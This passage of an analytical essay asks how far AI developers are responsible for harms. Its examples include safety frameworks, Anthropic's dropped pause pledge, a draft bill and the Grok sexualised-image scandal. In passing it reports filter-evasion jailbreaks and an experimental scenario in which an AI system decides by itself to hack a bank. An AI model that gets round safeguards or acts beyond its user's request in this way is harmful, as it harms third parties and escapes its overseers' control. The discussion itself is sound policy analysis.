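Developers also warn about harm that hasn't happened yet. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) argues that these warnings are convenient for them, because talk of unprecedented power attracts investment and a slowdown could give some companies time to increase their revenue before selling shares to the public. Houser also calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies for something that absorbs blame so that it never reaches a person. Discussing what AI might decide to do in the future draws attention away from what companies are doing with it now.

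Houser accepts that many of the people giving the warnings believe them, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed that the technology is dangerous. A warning can be sincere, correct and good for business, as Anthropic's warning about Mythos probably was. The fact that a company benefits from a warning is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but not to dismiss the warning.

People with no stake in the company are one source of such evidence. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see independently of the companies that the speed of development is very worrying. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked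 with the AI industry. Excluding people with such ties makes the letter more credible. The signatories are excellent judges of how fast AI is improving at mathematics but have no special expertise in whether it could destroy humanity, so their letter is much better evidence of that progress than of the danger.

How specific a warning is also helps show whether it is meant to inform the public or promote the product. If Calder says Osier is frighteningly powerful, it has mostly praised its product. If it says Osier can find faults in a common type of pump controller, and that water companies should disconnect those controllers from the internet by March, people can act on the warning and check whether it was right. A developer that records its warnings and later reports which ones were wrong gives people a reason to believe the next one. OpenAI did some of this when it released the full GPT-2.

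Comparing what a company tells different audiences can also reveal misleading claims. A developer that tells legislators its model could cause a catastrophe, but tells customers they can trust it with anything, is misleading at least one of those groups.

The most persuasive evidence that a company believes its own warning is a sacrifice it wouldn't otherwise make. Withholding a model doesn't always qualify, because scarcity can make a product more desirable. Paying for tests that might delay a profitable launch is harder to explain as marketing. If Calder's executives had warned the public about AI and infrastructure in the month they refused their researcher three weeks to test Osier on a pump, the refusal would be better evidence of what they believed.

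## Should developers govern the technology they build?

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at a summit in England in November 2023 that developers of the most advanced AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments expected these developers to test their models and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangers. They did not specify who should check those plans or what should happen to a developer that had none.

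### Three different duties

A developer may have a duty to govern itself by setting limits on its own conduct and keeping to them. It may have a duty to obey rules that other people make and enforce. It may also have a duty to help write those rules. These duties have different justifications, but executives and politicians often treat them as one, so that a company that promises to behave well seems to have earned a say in the law.

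Calder has to govern itself because it often knows about a danger before anyone else does. No regulator could have ordered tests of a skill that only Calder's researchers had seen. Calder also has to accept outside rules, because it profits from a launch and will tend to judge its own risks leniently, and the townspeople who bear those risks can't vote its executives out. It has a duty to help with the rules because it knows how models fail, and legislators need someone to explain that to them.

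Accepting one duty doesn't commit a company to the others. Calder could set strict limits on Osier and still oppose regulation because it expects officials to do the job badly. It could obey every law and do nothing more, skipping the pump test unless a law required it. Or it could accept a regulator's authority without helping to design the rules, just as most restaurants obey hygiene laws they had no part in writing. The duty to help is also fairly small. Calder should tell legislators what it knows, but it doesn't have to draft a bill, and they are free to reject any bill it does draft.

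### How a safety framework works

Developers govern themselves mainly through safety frameworks. A developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what to do when a model reaches it. Calder might commit not to sell any model that takes over a pump in at least 5% of attempts until safeguards reliably block the attack. Its executives could then no longer treat each launch as a fresh decision. But Calder would still judge whether a model had reached the threshold, and it could rewrite the rule.

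Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to filter dangerous requests, control who gets exemptions from the filters, and keep trying to break its own safeguards. It also publishes risk reports, which it aims to have outside experts review, explaining why it believes a model's benefits justify the remaining risks.

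In May 2024, 20 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. More than a year later, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The frameworks that did appear were mostly weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing anything, though Stelling and colleagues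 acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Vague wording was a common fault, and it protects companies by making it hard to show that they have broken a promise.

### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises. Starting in July 2023, the companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company got a point for an item if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had kept that promise.

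OpenAI scored highest with 83%, the average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and earlier signatories generally did better. The companies did worst at protecting their models' parameters from theft. Their average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. A high score doesn't show that the promise made a difference, since OpenAI might have done the same work without it. The study is better evidence of a flaw in the arrangement. The White House obtained promises but created no way to check them, so the public can't tell a company that kept its word in private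 from one that ignored it.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, whatever its competitors did, if it could not make its models acceptably safe. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the recommendations used to be promises, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For instance, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research have controls that bind even its chief executive, but does not commit unconditionally to meeting that standard.

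Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its pledge would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility on risk. Anthropic's policy adds that careful developers would also be unable to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful ones would set the pace.

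Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said another reason for it was that the pledge had created pressure inside Anthropic to understate what its models could do, because admitting that a model was dangerous might have forced a pause. This is a serious problem with any framework in which a company judges its own models. But Anthropic could have reduced the pressure without abandoning the pledge by letting outsiders decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

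Karnofsky also points out, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the pledge was always weaker than many people had thought.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted the logic of Anthropic's argument but objected to its wording. Anthropic writes that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, but Hashim argued that it could and has chosen not to. He concluded that voluntary commitments won't work. Anthropic's policy supports part of this criticism. The company writes there that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that situation.

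Anthropic did keep a narrower commitment. It says it will follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead, and will follow its industry recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Restraint requires the least sacrifice in these cases and also achieves the most, because no competitor overtakes the company that stops.

### What competition does to a careful developer

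Suppose Calder has one competitor, Tarn, with a similar model. Each company can test for three more months or launch now. The table shows their hypothetical profits in millions of dollars.

| | Tarn tests | Tarn launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Calder tests** | Calder 10, Tarn 10 | Calder 3, Tarn 15 |
| **Calder launches** | Calder 15, Tarn 3 | Calder 7, Tarn 7 |

If Tarn tests, Calder earns 15 by launching and 10 by testing. If Tarn launches, Calder earns 7 by launching and 3 by testing. Calder earns more by launching either way, and Tarn faces the same choice, so both launch and earn 7. Each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Promising each other to test doesn't help much, because each could gain 5 by breaking the promise.

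Now suppose a government fines any company 6 for launching without the tests. After the fine, launching earns Calder 9 if Tarn tests and 1 if Tarn launches, so testing pays better in both cases. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and both are better off than without it. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it won't follow alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can also change these incentives themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract the best staff and customers until others copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, a reputation for care worth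 more than 5 to Calder would have the same effect as the fine.

The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience, but the mechanism is plausible, especially for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a competitor that keeps going might gain far more than it loses by attracting fewer recruits. Amodei also admits that a company influences others most when it leads the field, and that its lead speeds up everyone else.

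In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. Their support is encouraging but easy to give, since every company in the table would also prefer that everyone tested.

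### Six weeks in November

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

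Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much difference this would make (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

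| Measure | Median estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

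The six-week delay shrinks to a few days largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so the next training run can start with better methods. The forecasters think their model slightly understates the effect of the delay, and their estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. But the delay and the longer legal wait differ so much that the ranking is probably right.

Measuring the delay this way overlooks part of its purpose. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and six weeks could be enough to make real progress on either. As a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic made these sacrifices voluntarily, nine months after dropping its pledge. But the public has no assurance that it would do the same next year with a competitor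 close behind.

Amodei argues that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology will do a great deal of good. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so American companies can't take that long without an international agreement. The forecasters would pause research as soon as possible to seek one, and resume slowly only if China refused. If they are right about how long the work will take, six weeks is far too short, but Anthropic couldn't gain the years needed by stopping alone.

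Being more careful than its competitors doesn't make Anthropic careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest the same, since the industry's best framework earned barely a third of the marks.

### What experts expect of governments

The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned governments as much responsibility as developers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. In three rounds in late 2025, they gave ratings and reasons, and could change their answers after reading one another's. This helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, although it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

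The experts rated the responsibility of both developers and governments at 4 to 5 out of 5 for most risks. They usually gave members of the public affected by AI a 2 or 3, although they considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert argued that governments have even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public "ultimately falls on them".

Competition was among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave it a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These figures summarise opinions and may be badly wrong, but the drop suggests the experts think governments and companies can reduce the danger from competition. The organisers conclude that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage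 while everyone shares the benefit.

Their definition of responsibility combined an obligation to act, the ability to act, and influence over the harm. A high rating for developers may therefore mean only that they can fix the problem, which gives them no claim to decide what the law should be.

### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. According to Politico's report, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control.

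Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, called the bill "a bad joke" and argued that it would explicitly permit AI companies to risk killing dozens of people without penalty. None of that summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the false murder tip, came close to the bill's threshold.

That last charge goes too far. A threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't make harm below that threshold lawful, just as a driver whom the police had no grounds to stop can still be punished for a crash. (The section after next covers developers' legal liability.) A government probably shouldn't be able to ban Osier because it might flood forty houses. But it should be able to order more tests or a correction, and a law that allows only a ban, and only in an emergency, leaves the company to deal with most dangers itself.

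The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Mowshowitz thought it would displace enough of them that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. He found it stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a rival proposal, and weaker in others.

Six weeks later, Amodei's essay took a different position on several of the disputed points.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
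|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court that a catastrophe is imminent | The government may act against an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

Anthropic's critics may not have caused these changes, but they could comment on the bill only because somebody leaked it. Companies have useful knowledge about how to regulate AI, and legislators would be foolish to ignore it. A company that offers them a draft should publish it at the same time, so that people with other interests can object before the wording is final.

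### Does more responsibility mean more power?

Merchant complains more broadly that AI companies gain power by presenting themselves as responsible. A company that writes a mild law for itself gets credit for supporting regulation, and Congress may lose interest in passing a stricter one. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Even if Calder is conscientious in deciding how much risk a town should bear, Calder is still the one deciding.

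Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the same objection to the whole project of building machines that could replace human workers, and writes, "No one voted for this." Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The two may agree about who should ultimately have authority, but companies are making decisions now that voters may be unable to reverse later.

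Outside evaluators don't solve this problem by themselves. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee would have, which Amodei compared to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei, despite his concern about the race, did not delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. An evaluator without legal powers can still find problems and make them public, as METR did at OpenAI, but only while the company allows it access.

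The US government has often preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June made the government's evaluation of frontier models voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. President Trump also signed the accord, which made self-regulation look publicly approved without adding any public control.

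The objection from legitimacy is convincing when a company's self-government replaces law, but much weaker when the company only restrains itself. Calder can test Osier for three more weeks without a mandate from voters, but it would need one to decide which towns deserve safe pumps. A company that controls a scarce model can end up making decisions of that kind, as Anthropic did when it chose who could use Mythos.

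### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the objection came from the government, when the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. According to Transformer, he could have labelled it a supply-chain risk or forced it to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

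Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called him a liar with a God complex who wanted personal control of the US military. On the day of the deadline, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a danger to its systems (Dispatches, *AI and Its Discontents*). Anthropic sued, and the government appealed a ruling in the case, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that spring.

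Michael's insult contained a serious argument that private companies run by unelected executives like Amodei should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That power belongs to the public, which elects the president to command the armed forces.

But Anthropic was refusing to supply a product for two purposes, which is very different from commanding an army. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and that same week it reached an agreement with xAI, Musk's AI company, for use in classified systems. Competition makes a company's restraint less effective, but it also makes that restraint less of a threat to democracy. The argument about private power would be much stronger if only one company could supply the technology.

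The "all lawful uses" standard also deferred less to democracy than its wording suggests. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argued that the law limits AI so little that nothing would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to the limit of its abilities. The worry about surveillance had a concrete basis, because three large unions had already sued two other departments, alleging that they used AI to monitor people for their political views. A supplier that declines to help officials do something isn't overruling Congress when Congress hasn't decided whether they may do it.

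A duty to accept outside rules requires a company to obey laws that apply to everyone, but it doesn't require the company to sell whatever an official asks for. Congress could settle both disputed uses by passing a law, and Anthropic would then have to obey any valid limits or argue publicly for changing them. Until Congress acts, a developer's own limits are a poor substitute for law because the next supplier can drop them.

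The dispute also makes it harder for companies to trust the officials who regulate them. Michael is now in charge of building the system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. A company will report its failures more readily if it trusts the government not to use them against it in an unrelated contract dispute.

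## Where does a developer's responsibility end when others use or change the model?

Between Calder's launch and the flood, Pumpwise connected Osier to live equipment and the night engineer approved its repair. Calder could point to either decision and say that its responsibility had ended by then. Developers have seven main arguments of this kind. Several came up in January 2026, when people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs.

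### What happened with Grok

xAI also owned the social network X, where users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted. The account then posted the result for everyone to see. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports that xAI had launched an image generator the year before with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, Grok apparently began granting a large number of requests to alter other people's pictures.

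On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which suggests a total of more than 23,000.

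| Date | What Musk or X said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it | No change to Grok |
| 8 January | – | Only paying users could make images with Grok on X |
| 14 January | Musk knew of no naked images of minors, and Grok made images only when users asked | Grok's X account stopped altering photos to show real people in revealing clothing |

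X suspended some users, according to Lawfare, but the January changes left gaps. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis only where such images were illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still giving updates on its own investigation in October.

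### The tool is neutral

An X user called DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. According to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*, Musk was replying to this post when he gave his warning on 3 January.

The AI critic Gary Marcus showed that someone skilled at getting around filters could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot write misinformation with fake references. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund replied sarcastically in 2023. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge takes his reply to mean that people who deliberately break a tool's filters are to blame for what it produces, and the company that made the tool is not.

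Solana was right that users make real choices. Someone who asked Grok to undress a classmate did something cruel, and xAI's failures don't excuse that. But xAI is still responsible for those failures. The Tech Policy Press article on shifting responsibility likewise says that individual misuse doesn't justify companies relaxing their safety measures.

Grok also differs from a pen because it helps people who can't draw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains this difference using the example of hacking tools. A traditional tool can perform a limited set of actions on targets its operator chooses, and only skilled people can use it. An AI agent chooses its own steps, may have effects that nobody specified, and lets unskilled people attack. Older tools usually loosened only one of these limits. Metasploit, for instance, gave many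 more people access to ready-made attacks, but the attacks came from a fixed collection and the operator still chose the target. An AI agent loosens all three limits at once, so none of them is left to contain the damage.

Solana's argument also depends on the user having broken a filter. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* reports that Musk suggested something similar when he said "adversarial hacking" might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. But users didn't need to hack Grok, which would comply if they typed "put her in a transparent bikini". A developer deserves much less blame when a user has defeated a serious safeguard than when the product does what anyone asks.

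### A free choice breaks the chain

Deccan Herald's *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images". This resembles a legal argument in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm. In their example, someone drops a lit cigarette in bracken. As the flames are dying, another person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré treat only the second person as the cause of the forest fire.

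On this view, if an intruder used Osier to burst a main, the intruder, not Calder, would have caused the flood. The night engineer, however, approved the repair without realising what the new pressure limit would do, and an uninformed choice doesn't break the chain of causation.

The argument is weaker where a duty exists to prevent harm that other people freely choose to cause. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely, but the decorator still had to pay, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. Similarly, a filter against undressing real people is there to prevent deliberate misuse by users. Even if only the users caused the images, xAI could have had a duty to prevent them.

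### How people judge the chain

Hart and Honoré thought that legal ideas of causation rest largely on common sense. Carro and Lagnado investigated people's common-sense judgments when an AI system is part of the causal chain. They ran five experiments about the same bank hacking, which followed a conversation between an AI system and a user called Henry Brown. The fourth was the experiment described earlier, in which a developer had skipped its tests or ignored their results. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the harm, deserved blame and could foresee the harm.

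In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the system only to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. In the second, with 159 participants, the group that read that Brown had ordered the hacking gave him about 87 and the system 47. The third, with 160, swapped the roles, so the system asked for money and Brown chose to hack. He received 94, compared with 74 for the system when it had made the same choice.

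The table gives the average ratings from the fourth experiment.

| Version | Party | Causation | Blame | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking; developer ignored its test results | User | 86 | 88 | 71 |
| | AI system | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| User asks only for money; developer skipped tests | User | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| | AI system | 73 | 68 | 61 |
| | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 |

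In the first version, Brown freely ordered a crime. Participants still gave the developer a blame rating of 78 and did not rate its causal role significantly lower than Brown's. Most people evidently don't think a user's free choice clears a developer of blame if it knew about the danger.

However, these ratings don't settle what developers owe. Brown made the same vague request for money in several experiments, but his blame fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a careless developer, even though in that version he also went grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised. In the fifth experiment, with 160 participants, it fell to 28 when the story described the AI system as two components, a language model and the software that carried out its steps. The earlier story had also mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may explain part of the drop, but describing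 the software in more detail didn't make his behavior any better.

Participants were also judging a disaster that had already happened, whereas a developer has to fulfill its duties without knowing whether one will happen. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive and don't claim that the ratings are correct. The results help predict how the public will react after an accident, but working out what a developer should have done beforehand requires looking at the reasons for and against each precaution.

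### Nobody could have foreseen it

Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in 2023 that it was "very difficult to really anticipate" a system's safety problems before people used it. OpenAI therefore focused heavily on watching how people used ChatGPT and reacting. Leike described the difficulty fairly, and nobody owes a precaution against a danger that a careful person wouldn't have thought of.

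The Algorithmic Bridge, which quotes Leike, replies that carmakers know how their cars work and can tell drivers how to use them, while AI companies gave everyone chatbots they couldn't write a manual for. A commenter objected that a manual is too much to ask for such a flexible product. That is probably true, but the unpredictability is a good reason to release the product in stages.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. xAI couldn't have known which woman's photograph someone would alter on 5 January. But apps that undress people in photos already existed, and xAI was offering an image generator with a sexual setting. It could easily have predicted that some people would use Grok to do the same.

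The company seems not to have looked very hard for risks from Grok. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A company that left a product out of its own risk assessment can't defend itself by saying that the harm was a surprise.

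### The developer had lost control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. For a hosted model, one company usually makes most of those decisions, but publishing the weights divides them among several parties. The developer controls training and release, a site like Hugging Face controls what it checks and displays, product builders control what the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

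Anyone can copy Drupal's code and build a fraudulent website, and the project isn't responsible for the fraud. But when somebody privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's team keeps it quiet until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to update. Because the team controls the timing of the announcement, it is responsible for giving site owners a fair chance to protect themselves.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a developer must answer for everything that people do with its published model. But the developer is still responsible for the decision to publish. Buytaert accepts that if a model made a catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. (The merits of open weights are a separate question, which an earlier section covers.)

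xAI could not have used this argument in January. Grok's image editor ran on the company's own service, and the company changed it within days when it wanted to.

### The deployer knew the setting better

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take care against catastrophic misuse. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that the law should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't make all of these safe, and rules for dialysis machines would make little sense for blenders.

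Ng's argument applies to much of what happened in the flood. Pumpwise knew that Osier would be repairing live pumps and could have required two people to approve any change to a safety limit. As Buytaert points out, a model can write a database command, but the product's builder sets the permissions that determine whether it runs.

But a manufacturer can measure a motor's speed and power and print them on a label, whereas no buyer could see Osier's tendency to raise pressure limits. Every product built on Osier inherited that fault. Pumpwise could work around the fault if it knew about it, but only Calder could retrain the model. Regulating applications also depends on someone running them openly, which an intruder using Osier to attack a pump would not do.

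The law can cover both models and applications. Buytaert compares AI to cars, for which governments set safety standards for manufacturers and separately license drivers. Many American states also hold bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who later hurt someone. In the Grok case, Ng's rule would still have applied to xAI, which both trained the model and ran the application.

### Somebody else would have built it

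In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone much more enthusiastic about it. Williams thought George could still refuse, and used the story against utilitarians, who would probably tell him to take the job. Jared Kaplan's defense of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was much like the utilitarian argument, since he reasoned that less careful companies would have continued.

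The argument has some force, because a refusal protects nobody if it doesn't change the outcome. Buytaert similarly thinks governments should block a model only if that would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than just send people to another country for the same thing.

But George has a reason to take the job only because he would do less harm than his replacement. A developer that uses this argument must be more careful than its competitors would be. If it releases the same product with the same faults that they would, the argument does not support the release.

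A replacement also has to be a real substitute for the developer's model. Other tools could already make fake sexual images before Grok did, but nobody else had attached that ability to the photographs on a major social network. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), a button for editing with Grok had recently begun to appear on images posted to X. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok made an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, though videos and still images aren't directly comparable.

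### Responsibility would deter useful work

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed SB 1047. He argued that developers would stop developing their technology if they were liable for bad uses of products built on it, and that open-source AI would suffer especially. Ng argues by comparison that motor makers under such a rule would have to close down or make their motors too weak to be useful. Buytaert adds that rules only the largest companies can satisfy may protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer.

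Making developers answer for every crime committed with their models would be a serious problem, because a small developer couldn't check what millions of strangers were doing and might sensibly publish nothing. California's governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether it would have had the effects LeCun predicted.

A duty that a developer can fulfil at a reasonable price should deter much less. X kept selling access to Grok after it stopped the Grok account from undressing people in photos, so the restriction evidently didn't make the business impossible. Too little responsibility also does harm, but to people other than the developer. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, complained that protection still came only after the abuse had happened.

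### A test for where responsibility ends

Each of the seven arguments is right about something. Other people's choices limit what a developer can control, and no one can guard against what they couldn't foresee. Some precautions also do little good or cost too much. Together these points suggest three questions about any precaution that a developer didn't take:

1. **Control:** Was there a time when the developer could have taken it, including before release?
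2. **Foresight:** Could a careful developer have foreseen this kind of harm at that time?
3. **Cost:** Would the precaution have prevented enough harm to justify the money, usefulness and privacy it took away?

If all three answers are yes, the developer should have taken the precaution and deserves blame for omitting it, even if a user or deployer also behaved badly. If any answer is no, the developer wasn't responsible for taking that precaution, though it may have had a duty to take a different one.

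The third question is partly arithmetic. Suppose that blocking Osier from changing pressure limits would cost Calder's customers $50,000 a year in slower repairs, but would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million flood from 2% to 0.2%. The expected loss would fall from $100,000 a year to $10,000. The block would save $90,000 for $50,000, so Calder should use it. If the block cost $200,000 a year, a clear warning to customers might be the better choice. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison for negligence in 1947.

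Whether somebody else would have built the model matters when calculating how much harm a precaution prevents. Calder's precaution prevents less harm if intruders could cause the same flood with another model. But the calculation must use the harm that would really have happened anyway, which is often far less than the developer claims.

When a developer adds up the cost of preventing misuse, it shouldn't include the money it would have made from that misuse. During the surge of images, X's head of product announced that the site had reached its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. If some of that traffic came from people using the model to undress strangers in photos, the prospect of losing it didn't justify letting them continue. The calculation also weighs everyone's losses equally, although the people harmed usually gain nothing from the product. For grave harms like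 the sexual abuse of children, a developer should accept precautions that cost considerably more than any monetary estimate of the damage.

### An ordinary crime, an open default and a retrained model

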